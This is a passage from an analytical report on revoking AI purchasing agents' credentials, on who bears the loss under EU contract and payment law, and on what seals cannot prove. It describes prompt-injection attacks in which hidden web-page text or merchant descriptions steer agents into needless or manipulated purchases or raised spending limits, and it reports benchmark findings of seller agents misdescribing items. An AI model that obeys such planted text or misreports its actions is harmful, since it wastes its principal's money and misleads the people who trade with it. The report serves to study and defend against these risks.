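At this rate the agent reaches the limit after 125 payments, or 62.5 minutes. Once Alder has taken an hour to notice, it hardly matters whether Hazel publishes the revocation in 15 minutes or 24 hours. Alder's agent normally makes about 125 purchases a month, so an alarm for sudden bursts of spending would probably help more than a faster provider. A thief could avoid such an alarm by adding only a few purchases a day.

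The cap can also fail at the end of the month. If the theft begins on 31 December and Alder's software automatically issues a January mandate for the same agent key, the thief can take another 5,000 euros.

The thief also chooses how often the agent pays and how much. During a five-minute cache, ten payments of 100 euros would cost Alder 1,000 euros instead of 400. At one payment of 40 euros per second, the attempted payments would total 12,000 euros in the same five minutes, and only the monthly limit would stop them.

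Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, proposes limiting how many times an agent can use a credential before renewing it. In a simulation of an agent that made 100 calls per unit of time, a credential valid for 60 units allowed 6,000 unauthorised calls after revocation. Immediate notification with a five-unit delay allowed 500, and a limit of 50 uses allowed 50. These results follow directly from the chosen settings, so the simulation illustrates the argument more than it tests it.

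The argument is sound, though. If Alder's agent had to renew its pass after ten payments of 40 euros, a thief could spend at most 400 euros before the renewal failed, however fast the agent worked. The limit applies to each credential, so six sub-agents with ten payments each could still spend 2,400 euros. The renewal service would have to count the payments itself, because a hijacked agent could misreport them.

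Blycha and colleagues argue that a responsible director could not approve an agent of this kind without measures that limit its authority and permit revocation. The table supports asking for both, because the limit reduces the worst case to 5,000 euros, and fast detection and revocation can cut the loss to a few hundred.

### Withdrawing one mandate

In Mandato, the principal or a supervising role signs a revocation that names the mandate's identifier. Racioppi's design both sends the revocation to every proxy that enforces the mandate and records it in the log. This is much more precise than revoking Alder's seal certificate, because Alder keeps the certificate and its other agents can carry on working.

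If all the agent's payments go through Alder's proxy, Cedar does not have to check anything. If the agent holds its own wallet key, Alder depends on Cedar and every other seller to look up the mandate's status. Article 24(4) does not cover the mandate, because it is not a certificate, and nobody has a legal duty to publish its status. The exception is a qualified attestation of attributes, to which Article 24 applies the same rules. If a qualified provider attested the agent's limits in this form, it would have to publish a revocation within 24 hours and offer free status information.

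Mandato's proxy refuses every request if its revocation data is older than a set maximum. Otherwise, an attacker could keep a withdrawn mandate usable by blocking the message that withdraws it. But the rule also means that an attacker who blocks the messages, or an ordinary network failure, can stop all of Alder's purchases.

For market data at 40 euros, the occasional halt is probably acceptable, and a maximum age of five minutes would limit this part of the loss to 400 euros at the rate above. A company whose agent buys spare parts for a hospital might decide differently. Alder could also vary the maximum by payment size, for example by accepting hour-old data for payments up to 40 euros and requiring fresh data above that. Racioppi has not published measurements of how quickly a revocation takes effect and leaves revocation across organisations for later work.

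When Cedar checks a mandate, it should record the information it relied on. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for a network of agents, recommends that every verification result include the source of the status information, when the verifier observed it and how fresh it was. If Alder later complains that Cedar ignored a revocation, Cedar can show that its information was two minutes old at the time of the check.

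Withdrawing the main mandate should also end the sub-mandates beneath it, since each depends on the whole chain. But a sub-agent that collects share prices might also have a separate mandate from Alder's accounts department, and would still be authorised to do that work. *VERA* (2026), a proposal for agents working across several companies, revokes only the link that has ended and keeps an agent active if another valid chain authorises it. Sellers would check this using signed evidence they already hold.

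A sub-agent may also never receive notice of the withdrawal. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing scheme, heartbeat-bound credentials, in which sub-agents need regular proof that the agent above them is still live. When the proofs stop, the sub-agents lose their authority after a known interval, even if no revocation message reaches them. But they also lose it if the main agent merely crashes.

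### KYC Seal's three paths

KYC Seal, the system that verifies company seals on the Ethereum blockchain, does check the certificate's current status each time someone uses the contract. However, it relies on a stored copy of that status. Vaziry and colleagues provide three ways to change it:

- The contract's owner removes the seal.
- The certificate holder, here Alder, signs a revocation with its seal key, and the registry checks the signature.
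- Anyone submits a revocation list that Hazel has signed. If the list contains the serial number of Alder's certificate, the registry permanently deactivates the certificate.

Alder can remove the seal or sign a revocation without waiting for Hazel. It should do so before asking Hazel to revoke the certificate, because Hazel may then block the seal key, leaving Alder unable to sign. Alder's revocation names the contract, the blockchain and the certificate but contains no one-time number, so if Alder later sealed the same contract with the same certificate, anyone could submit the old revocation and remove the new seal. Vaziry and colleagues expect the normal replacement of certificates to prevent this, so Alder should get a new certificate before sealing the contract again.

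The path through the revocation list is weak because it depends on somebody submitting the list to the blockchain and paying the network fee. A smart contract cannot download a file from Hazel's website, so if Hazel publishes its list at two on Friday, every check on the blockchain will still succeed until somebody submits it. The design does not oblige anyone to do this. Alder has a strong reason to submit the list after a theft, but a dishonest or bankrupt company does not, and its customers may not know that a new list exists.

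A temporary suspension could also end a certificate permanently on the blockchain. Revocation lists may include suspended certificates, and the registry, as Vaziry and colleagues describe it, searches only for the serial number. If Alder's certificate were suspended for two days and someone submitted a list during that time, Alder could not register the same certificate again.

### Whether the revocation has reached everyone

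Revocation is easiest to enforce if one program controls all the agent's actions. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a broker that holds the credentials for an agent's cloud systems, so that the agent has none of its own. The broker checks for revocation just before it carries out an action, so a revocation can also stop an action that has been approved but not carried out. Like Mandato's proxy, the broker does not act if it cannot reach the status service.

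Revocation is less reliable if the message has to pass through several systems. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, sent revocations to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways, the programs that pass on an agent's requests to its tools. Both receivers confirmed and stored the message, but the researchers had blocked one of them from informing its gateways. In each of the 30 rounds, and again when they repeated the whole experiment, 112 of 225 calls still went through, compared with none when they left the connection alone.

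The 49.78% is the share of calls assigned to the blocked receiver, so it does not measure how often such failures happen in practice. The result still shows that a confirmation of receipt is weak evidence. In a further test, a live agent made 344 more calls after an incomplete revocation, and these changed files or databases 145 times. After a complete revocation, it tried 31 more calls, and the gateways refused them all.

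Alder should therefore ask its proxy and its payment provider to confirm that they have blocked the agent, not only that they received the message. It should then watch the account for a while. Liu and colleagues count a revocation as complete only if every known gateway has confirmed the block and no forbidden action has occurred during a set period. This check still misses any gateway that Alder has forgotten about.

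### What to withdraw first

If only the purchasing agent is compromised, Alder should first block the agent's access to money, because this works even if sellers check nothing. It should then withdraw the mandate, which stops further orders on credit from sellers who check the mandate's status. Alder can keep its seal certificate, provided the agent had no access to the sealing service.

If the thief could obtain seals, Alder also has to ask Hazel to revoke the certificate, because the thief may be sealing contracts and invoices unrelated to the agent's budget. In the meantime, Alder can cut off the thief's login to the sealing service. Revocation is very disruptive for a company that uses one certificate for everything. If 20 agents each use it to buy 5,000 euros of goods and services a month, 100,000 euros of monthly purchases stop until Alder has a new certificate and has sealed 20 new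 mandates. Separate certificates for important agents would reduce this disruption.

### Payments already under way

Some payments may go through even after Alder has withdrawn everything. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an agent that has left a message in another company's queue and made a reservation there. Its owner cancels the task, revokes its token and sees the program close, yet the queue still completes the transaction. In their tests, cancelling the task or withdrawing the authority stopped an action the agent had already scheduled only if there was also a barrier at the point where the action would take effect.

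Stablecoin payments have the same weakness. Suppose Alder's agent has signed 20 payment authorisations of 40 euros each, which the sellers have not yet submitted to the blockchain. The token's program checks the agent's signature, the time limits and the balance, but not the mandate or the seal certificate, so the sellers can still collect 800 euros after Alder revokes both. Alder can cancel the authorisations if the token allows it, or move the money out of the wallet so that the transfers fail. A thief who has the wallet key can try to move the money first. Acting quickly matters less if the authorisations have short expiry times.

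Revocation does not reverse settled payments. Zhu and Wang treat completed actions as historical facts that a later withdrawal of authority cannot undo. If the thief spent 400 euros before Alder stopped the agent, the sellers have the money, and Alder can recover it only through a refund or a legal claim.

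## When the operator is bound and who bears the loss

A seal can show that an order came from Alder, but not whether Alder has to pay for it. Contract law determines whether Alder owes Cedar money, and payment law separately determines whether Alder can get money back from its bank. If Alder owes Cedar 40 euros and the bank refunds a faulty payment, Alder still owes Cedar the 40 euros.

### How contract law treats an automated order

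UNCITRAL, the UN commission on international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under Article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed what the system did.

Article 7 determines whose act an automated order is. If the two companies have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, that procedure applies. Otherwise the act belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the result was unexpected.

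The guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with the Model Law lists factors that help identify this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For Alder's agent, all three point to Alder. The software vendor may run the servers, but it did not set the spending limits and does not receive the data.

Article 7 establishes only that the order is Alder's and not the software's. National law decides what follows, including whether Alder can cancel because of a mistake. Countries can also adopt the optional Article 8, under which Cedar may not rely on an order if two conditions are met:

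- Alder could not reasonably have expected the order.
- Cedar knew, or should have known, that Alder did not expect it.

This is a limited exception. UNCITRAL's starting point is that a business using an automated system bears the risk of what the system produces.

### What courts have decided

Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached a similar result in October 2012. A customer had booked two seats on an airline's website and entered "still unknown" as the second passenger's name. The airline's system confirmed the booking and charged for both seats, although the airline required a name at the time of booking. The court held that declarations made through a booking system come from the company that uses it, not from the system. Their meaning depends on how a human recipient would reasonably understand them, not on how the software processes them. The court therefore found no contract for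 the second seat.

The rule about who makes the declaration carries over easily to AI agents, because it does not depend on how the software reaches its decisions. The rule about meaning could work against Cedar. If a person would have seen that an order contradicted itself, Cedar cannot rely on its software's acceptance of that order.

*Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, concerned trades between two programs. A fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine had cut it off from outside market data. A program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 then sold ether at a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

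The court found for B2C2 by four judges to one. The programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so the majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known and intended. They found he had not set the fallback price to exploit other traders' mistakes. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked whether a reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have recognised a fundamental error at once.

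The majority's test is hard to apply to an agent that runs on a language model, because no programmer chose the price. The Model Law's drafters considered a rule for inferring a company's state of mind from how it designed and deployed its system, but they dropped it and left the question to judges. Mance's test seems better suited to AI agents, since it depends on how a reasonable person would view the transaction.

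In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that a passenger could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Another page of the airline's website stated the opposite. As Blycha and colleagues note, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

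The Air Canada decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned misleading information, not a purchase by a machine. The airline also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Still, a company that blames its own software is unlikely to do much better in other courts. None of the three cases involved an agent that chose what to buy, so a court would have to extend them to Alder's situation.

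### An order above the mandate's limit

Suppose Alder's agent orders three data sets for 120 euros, although its mandate allows only 100 euros per payment. When a human employee exceeds their authority, courts apply the rules on apparent authority. A typical version is in the UNIDROIT Principles, an international set of model contract rules. Under it, a company cannot deny its representative's authority if it led the other side to reasonably believe that the authority existed.

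An AI agent is not a legal person, so a court could apply this rule only by analogy. The court would also have to decide which country's version to use, because Rome I, the EU regulation on the law governing contracts, does not cover whether a representative can bind a company.

If Cedar received the mandate with the order, it could not reasonably believe that the agent was allowed to spend 120 euros, and Alder would probably not have to pay. This should hold even though nobody at Cedar read the mandate, because Cedar chose to let software accept its orders. The German court's approach leads to the same result, since a person who read both documents would notice the contradiction.

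Cedar has a better argument if the order itself carries Alder's qualified seal. Because a company may exceed its own limit, Cedar could argue that the seal showed a new decision by Alder. The argument is weaker if Cedar knows that the agent can obtain seals without human approval. Checking with Alder before delivering would be sensible.

Alder might do worse under Article 8 of the Model Law. It would have to show that it could not reasonably have expected the order, but it presumably set a limit because it thought the agent might overspend. Blycha and colleagues argue that companies ought to know about such harm because incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have been published. However, the Model Law leaves the ordinary rules on representation in place, which helps Alder.

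If Alder does not disclose the limit, however, it would probably have to pay, because Cedar could reasonably believe that the agent had authority. Alder let the agent use its seal, or sealed a statement vouching for the agent's key, and 120 euros is not an unusual sum for market data. But an order for 50,000 euros from an agent that had never spent more than 80 at once should make Cedar suspicious.

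The monthly limit is harder, because Cedar cannot see what the agent has spent elsewhere. Alder should probably bear the risk that an order exceeds this limit, since only Alder can track the total. Alder could shift the risk by stating in the mandate that an order is valid only with a confirmation that Alder's proxy has reserved the money.

Alder can also become liable afterwards. If its staff discover the 120-euro order and use the data anyway, a court may well treat this as approval. Even without approval, Cedar might be able to claim the value of the data under national rules on unjust enrichment.

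### An order that outsiders induced

Now suppose text on a web page tricks the agent into spending 80 euros on two data sets that Alder does not need. The order is within every limit, and Cedar has no reason to doubt it. Alder will almost certainly have to pay. Otherwise, sellers would bear the risk of software they did not choose and cannot inspect.

The position is different if Cedar planted the text. Most legal systems let the victim of a fraud cancel the contract, whether the fraudster deceived a person or a person's software.

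In an intermediate case, Cedar did nothing wrong but should have noticed. Alder normally places about four orders a day. If Cedar receives 60 identical orders in half an hour, worth 2,400 euros, a human salesperson would probably call the customer. Under Article 8, Alder could argue that Cedar should have known something was wrong. But Alder would also have to show that it could not reasonably have expected the manipulation, which is difficult because such attacks are well known. National rules on mistake or good faith might help Alder more. Under either route, Alder would need evidence of the manipulation.

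Cedar's own agent might also manipulate other agents. Suppose that, while negotiating, it discovers a phrase that makes other companies' agents order twice as much, and nobody at Cedar knows. Under Article 7, its messages count as Cedar's. It is much less clear whether they amount to fraud, because fraud usually requires intent and no person at Cedar had any. A court following the *Quoine* majority would look for knowledge among Cedar's programmers and might find none, but Mance's test could still protect Alder if the resulting order was obviously a mistake.

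### A stolen sealing key

A thief who obtains Alder's login to the sealing service can order on credit in Alder's name. Article 7 of the Model Law does not settle who is responsible. UNCITRAL distinguishes between attributing a system's output to the person behind it and verifying who sent a message, and the Model Law covers only attribution.

Alder first has to rebut the presumption that a qualified seal creates about the order's origin. If Alder succeeds, the order is not Alder's, and Cedar would have to argue that Alder was responsible for the order appearing to be its own.

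Courts may be reluctant to accept this. In 2011 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered an eBay sale that a woman's partner had started from her account without her knowledge. The court held that the sale did not bind her, even if she had stored her password carelessly. UNCITRAL's older Model Law on Electronic Commerce, from 1996, however, sometimes lets recipients rely on a message that an unauthorised person sent.

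A seal from a certified device deserves more trust than an eBay password, so a court might go further to protect Cedar. But one theft is a weak basis for saying that Alder led Cedar to trust the order. Cedar may do better to claim damages, if national law allows it, on the ground that Alder protected the login badly or waited too long to request revocation. Once the provider publishes the revocation, Cedar can no longer reasonably rely on new seals.

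If the thief stole only the agent's key, Alder is in a better position, because the agent's signature carries no presumption of origin.

### Whether the bank has to refund the payment

The EU has no special regime for payments by AI agents, according to Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026), so the existing payment services directive, PSD2, applies. Under Article 64, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented in the form agreed with the bank. The consent can cover a series of payments, which suits agents. But it is unclear what happens when an authorised agent produces an "unauthorised outcome", as Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) notes.

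Suppose Alder has an account at Linden and gives its agent access to it. The agent's mandate sets a 100-euro limit, but the agent pays 120 euros. If Linden didn't know about the limit and its contract with Alder treats the agent's login as consent, the payment is probably authorised. If Linden had agreed to enforce the limit, Alder has a strong argument that it never consented to the payment. Freshfields (2026) found no guidance on who is liable when an agent exceeds a customer's spending limit.

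American consumer law is clearer about this, though less favourable to the payer. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) describes a presumption that a transfer is authorised if the consumer gave an agent the credentials to make payments, even if the agent then did something the consumer did not intend.

If Alder denies having authorised a payment, Article 72 of PSD2 requires Linden to prove that Alder did. A record showing that the agent used the correct credentials is not necessarily enough. Under Article 73, Linden must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reason to suspect fraud by Alder. Under Article 74, Linden can make Alder bear up to 50 euros of the loss if someone stole the credentials, and all of it if Alder acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

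These rules protect companies less than they protect consumers. Article 61 allows Linden and a business customer to exclude Articles 72 and 74, but not Article 73. Alder may therefore be entitled to a refund of an unauthorised payment but have to prove that the payment was unauthorised, and it may have to bear more than 50 euros of the loss. Alder should read its contract with the bank before connecting an agent to the account. Member states may give very small businesses the same protection as consumers.

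PSD2 also requires strong customer authentication for most electronic payments. For a remote payment, the customer's approval must be tied to the amount and the payee. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard considers such authentication impossible when a payment is made without the customer's involvement. That is true of the individual payment, but exemptions exist. Alder could add Cedar to a list of trusted payees and authenticate that change once, after which Linden may skip authentication for payments to Cedar. The exemption for small remote payments would not help, because it covers only payments of up to 30 euros.

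If Linden fails to require strong authentication, Alder bears no loss under Article 74 unless Alder acted fraudulently. But a business may have agreed to waive this rule too.

None of these refund rules helps if Alder pays in stablecoins from a wallet it controls itself, because there is no payment provider to refund the money.

### What the new Payment Services Regulation changes

The EU is replacing much of PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reported that the Council adopted its first-reading position on 29 October by 27 votes to none. At the beginning of November, Parliament still had to approve the text, and the chair of its economic committee had said in May that she would recommend accepting it without amendments. Most of the Regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force (Clifford Chance, 2026), which would be late 2028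 if it enters into force in early 2027.

The final compromise text from April is in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The article numbers may still change.

| Subject | PSD2 | April text | Can a business and its bank agree otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to a payment | Article 64 | Article 49 | Only on withdrawing consent |
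| Proof of authorisation | Article 72 | Article 55 | Yes |
| Refund of unauthorised payments | Article 73 | Article 56 | No |
| The payer's share of the loss | Article 74 | Article 60 | Yes |
| Spending limits | Article 68, if both sides agree | Article 51, which the bank must offer | Under the new text, the customer can choose not to set a limit, but the bank must offer one |

The articles on consent, spending limits, proof and refunds neither mention AI agents nor require anyone to attribute every payment instruction to a legal person. Such a requirement would make little sense, because many payers are human beings. The closest rule, in Article 46, keeps PSD2's requirement that a payment initiation firm such as Rowan identify itself for every payment, but this does not identify Rowan's customer.

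A new paragraph in Article 49 makes a payment unauthorised if a third party initiated or changed it without the customer's consent. This clearly covers a thief who uses the agent's stolen credentials. It is less clear whether the paragraph covers someone who plants text on a web page for the agent to read.

Alder could argue that this person initiated the payment, using the agent as a tool. But the Regulation describes some payments by deceived humans as "fraudulent authorised" payments, which suggests that deception alone does not make a payment unauthorised. Article 59 allows refunds for such payments if the fraudster posed as the customer's bank, but only for consumers. By analogy, it seems more likely that a payment by a deceived agent would be authorised too, and that Alder would get nothing from Linden.

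The rule on spending limits is probably the most useful one for Alder. Linden will have to offer limits per payment or per period and refuse any payment above them. If Alder raises a limit remotely, the increase takes effect only after four hours, unless Alder has changed or switched off the delay. If Alder set limits of 100 euros per payment and 5,000 euros a month, Linden would refuse the 120-euro payment. The monthly limit would also stop Alder's six sub-agents from spending more than 5,000 euros a month between them, provided they all paid from this account and the limit covered all of them.

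Banks will also have to monitor payments for fraud and suspend those they have good reason to suspect. Freshfields warns that agents can legitimately produce suspicious-looking patterns in seconds, and suggests that banks consider the agent's identity and the customer's original instruction. Alder could help by giving Linden a copy of the mandate.

Payment instruments designed for small sums may give Alder less protection. If an instrument allows only payments of up to 50 euros, Article 29 lets the provider exclude some of the proof and refund rules when, for example, payments are anonymous. Lowering the agent's limit from 100 to 50 euros could therefore reduce Alder's possible loss on each payment but also remove its right to a refund.

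### Claims against the vendor and the model's developer

If Alder has to pay Cedar and gets nothing from Linden, it may want compensation from the companies that supplied the agent. The Model Law does not affect such claims, so they depend mainly on Alder's contracts. Software vendors often limit their liability to the fees a customer has paid over a certain period. If Alder pays 1,200 euros a year and the contract limits liability to one year's fees, a defect that costs Alder 5,000 euros leaves it at least 3,800 euros short.

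Alder may have no contract with the model's developer, and legal systems differ on whether it can sue without one. German law generally does not compensate purely financial losses caused by negligence outside a contract. Belgian law is more open to such claims. Since 2025 it has also let a customer sue its supplier's subcontractor directly, although the subcontractor can usually rely on the liability limits in the customer's contract with the supplier.

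Alder would also have to show what the developer did wrong. A model that follows instructions on a web page may be defective, or Alder may have given it too much access without a gatekeeper. Both companies will often have contributed to the loss.

Alder cannot claim under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, because only natural persons can. The Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and it excludes property and data that people use only for professional purposes. Purely financial loss is not covered, so even a consumer whose agent wasted 5,000 euros could not claim that money under the Directive.

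The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would mainly have made fault and causation easier to prove under national law.

Payment law could make a vendor liable in another way. The law firm Ashurst asks whether a company that operates or provides an agent needs a licence as a payment initiation firm when the agent starts payments through open banking. If Alder's vendor counted as such a firm, it would have to prove that payments were authorised as far as its own part in them went, and compensate Linden for unauthorised payments it was responsible for. The new Regulation also makes technical suppliers that serve the payee or the payment firms liable if they fail to support strong authentication, but this would not cover a vendor that serves only Alder, the payer.

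### Whether the law has an attribution gap

The Model Law's drafters assumed that existing contract law could deal with unexpected actions by automated systems. But they acknowledged that AI systems can be hard to explain and their outputs hard to trace, which could make the law difficult to apply.

Blycha and colleagues believe the problem is much more serious and call it the "legal attribution gap". They think courts work too slowly, and too long after the event, to allocate responsibility among agents that act in seconds and across several companies. The gap also affects who owns the data and other value that agents produce.

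They propose a registry that would link each agent to an identified legal person. Software would check the agent's actions against machine-readable legal terms as the agent worked. Payment lawyers are having a similar debate. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) discussed whether existing payment law could adapt or had structural gaps, and noted that "agent" had no agreed definition.

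For a simple purchase between Alder and Cedar, existing law seems good enough. Alder deployed the agent, the seal identifies Alder, and the rules on attribution fairly directly treat the agent's actions as Alder's. Blycha and colleagues partly support this view in their own discussion of negligence, where they argue that a company cannot escape liability by claiming that its agent behaved unpredictably, since harm of this general kind is foreseeable.

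Their case is stronger on enforcement, since Cedar cannot sue a wallet's owner without knowing who it is, and a lawsuit over 40 euros would cost far more than Cedar could recover.

The law is also unclear when several companies' agents work together. Suppose Alder's agent appoints a sub-agent that another company runs, and the sub-agent buys the wrong data. Alder wanted the data, but the other company controlled the sub-agent's settings, so the factors in the UNCITRAL guide point to different companies. A mandate would help only if it stated clearly on whose behalf the sub-agent was acting.

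It is hard to judge whether a registry would solve these problems, because Blycha and colleagues still list its legal basis and practical testing among their open questions. They also recognise that some participants may stay outside the system, and a dishonest buyer would have good reason to do so.

Companies that trade regularly can remove much of the uncertainty by agreeing terms in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft terms for this purpose, which the European Law Institute had not yet approved in May. Alder and Cedar could agree, for example, that Alder must pay for any order signed with the agent's key and within the visible mandate, until Cedar receives notice of revocation. They could also require a person to confirm any order above 100 euros. Such terms work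 less well for agents that deal with each other only once.

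## What the seal cannot show about the agent's behaviour, and which records can

Alder usually has to pay for what its agent orders. It may have a defence, or a claim against someone else, if it can prove that an outsider manipulated the agent or that the software was faulty. The seal on the order does not help prove either, because a foolish order can carry a seal as valid as a sensible one's.

### Two orders on the same day

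On Tuesday morning, Alder's staff ask the agent for November freight prices. It compares three sellers and buys the data from Cedar for 40 euros. In the afternoon, while reading about shipping routes, the agent opens a web page with hidden text aimed at AI agents. The text leads the agent to treat the November data as faulty and look for a corrected set. None exists, and the agent orders the November data again for another 40 euros.

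Cedar did not write the page and does not know about it. Its software checks both orders.

| What Cedar can check | Morning order | Afternoon order |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's seal and certificate | Valid | Valid |
| The mandate | In force | In force |
| The amount, against the limit of 100 euros | 40 euros | 40 euros |
| The seller, against the approved list | Approved | Approved |
| The order number | New | New |

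The times and order numbers differ, so the hashes and seals differ too, but every check gives the same result. Cedar might notice that Alder is buying a file it already has, but has no particular reason to object, since a customer may want a licence for a second office.

After a successful validation, at least six facts are still open:

- which model, version and instructions were running
- whether text from outside manipulated the agent
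- whether the purchase was what Alder wanted
- whether a person reviewed it
- whether the statements in the sealed data are true
- how the agent will act next time

For example, if the order states that the data is for internal use, the seal proves only that the statement came from Alder. Alder could still resell the data.

Better signatures would not close these gaps. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) analysed version 0.2 of AP2, Google's payment protocol for agents. They point out that the signatures on AP2's mandates protect a transaction after signing, but not the product descriptions, messages and tool results that shaped it.

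### How easily outside text can steer an agent

For *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping assistant on AP2 with four cooperating agents, all running Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked it for basketball shoes for outdoor use. In ten runs with honest product descriptions, the rankings made sense. When one merchant's description contained instructions to the agent, that merchant's product ranked first in all ten runs, and in six of them it clearly contradicted the customer's request. The mandates remained cryptographically valid. In ten further runs with a dishonest customer, the assistant disclosed data from someone else's account twice.

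This small experiment used a single shopping request and measured rankings, not completed purchases. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also an old model by now.

Aviv and colleagues studied the newer version of the protocol. They listed 48 threats and rated eight of them as high in at least one configuration. No complete public deployment existed, so they built their own test system and demonstrated attacks covering all eight.

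One demonstration targets the spending limit. A customer wants a camera for at most $50. The merchant suggests in its terms that the purchase may need a higher limit, and the agent drafts a mandate that lets any seller collect up to $80. The customer approves it on screen, so when the agent later pays $80 for the same camera, the payment is within the limits the customer signed. Alder would have the same problem if it let its agent propose the figures in its mandate, because the seal would then cover a limit that a seller had suggested.

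Models differ greatly in how they respond to manipulation. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated Microsoft market where agents for up to 100 customers deal with agents for up to 300 restaurants and contractors. The researchers let businesses advertise with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or embedded instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these. Embedded instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send every payment to the manipulator.

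Those models were from 2025, but a November 2026 test suggests that the problem persists. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and 53 legitimate ones, and had six models carry out ordinary tasks on them. The agents completed the harmful step in between 11% (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 35% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) of scam runs. Several of the six are among their makers' cheaper models, so the best available models might do better. But the rebuilt sites always displayed a warning sign before the final step, which real fraudsters need not do.

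Agents went ahead in 28% of the scams that asked for money but in only 2% of those that asked for credentials, card details or wallet access. When Wu and colleagues asked the same models whether a site was a scam, the models recognised 97% of the scam sites. So most of these models could recognise the fraud when asked, but did not reliably do so while carrying out a task.

### Mistakes and dishonest sellers

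An agent can also waste money without any hidden instructions. In the experiment closest to Alder's situation, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (*Agent Money Benchmark*, 2026) gave 12 models small budgets to buy data through x402. The sellers were simulated, but the payments were real stablecoin transfers. Each model tried 80 payment tasks, and 175 of the 960 runs failed.

Agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases when a seller asked for a second payment for data they had already bought. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of its requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid all nine. Three models passed 79 of the 80 tasks. Each model tried each task only once, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance. The authors' company runs the gateway that the models used.

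The benchmark also included 76 research questions, and one result shows how little a payment record reveals. Two models, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Luna, bought identical hourly prices for $0.0075 each. A seller would have seen two identical purchases, but GLM's answer scored 87 out of 100 and Luna's scored zero.

Agents may also choose badly. In Microsoft's simulation, every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. In the market for contractors, even the least biased model accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Showing agents 100 search results instead of three reduced the total benefit to customers by 4.3% for GPT-4o and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. If Alder's agent behaved like this, Cedar could win Alder's orders by answering first, whatever its price.

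Sellers' agents make false statements too. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market with 100 agents and tested five models in the role of 20 of them. The standard instructions told the agents to list only what they owned and to describe it truthfully. Even so, in 15.4% of the deals the tested sellers made, the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. A qualified seal on such an offer would prove which company had made it, but not that the item was available or matched its description.

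One good purchase is also weak evidence that the next will be good. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gave four models eight attempts at each of 50 tasks in simulated banks. On the 25 tasks without further input from a user, GPT-6.1 Sol did best, succeeding in 55% of its attempts, but it succeeded in all eight attempts on only eight of the tasks. Gemini 4 Argon solved 19 of the 25 at least once but none of them every time.

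### When the company's own tool turns against it

In late October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Scripps News' *North Korean hackers suspected in record $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft* (2026) reports that a US blockchain intelligence firm considers a North Korean unit the likely culprit. North Korea denies responsibility.

Binance published its account of the theft on 3 November. According to *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026), the campaign began in June, when an engineer tried to install a popular AI coding tool and downloaded malicious software. Binance's security team noticed and replaced the device, but the attackers had already obtained information about the engineer and others on the team. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) and *Binance Traces $6.34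 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) both mention a fake recruitment process and the use of Binance's internal AI tools, which according to EconoTimes helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets.

The AI tooling was one of several techniques, and Binance's chief executive said that the theft did not result from "one mistake or one breach", so it would be wrong to call this a theft by AI agent. But the case shows why a company cannot judge its risk by looking only at the agent that makes purchases. If Alder's engineers use an AI assistant that can reach the sealing service, whoever controls the assistant may be able to obtain genuine seals, even if the purchasing agent is working correctly. Cedar would see Alder's name on the order but no sign of the intruder.

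### Matching the open facts to records

Other records can supply part of what the seal leaves open. None of them settles its question completely.

| Open fact | Record that can help | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Model, version and instructions | Hardware attestation of the running code | Models that run on another company's servers |
| Outside manipulation | A decision log that includes what the agent read | Whether the text caused the purchase |
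| What Alder wanted | The staff's original request | Wishes that nobody wrote down |
| Human review | A signed approval | Whether the reviewer understood the order |
| Truth of sealed statements | Independent sources, such as delivery records | Promises about the future |
| Future behaviour | Independent tests and certification | New situations and later changes to the agent |

### Decision logs and how to protect them

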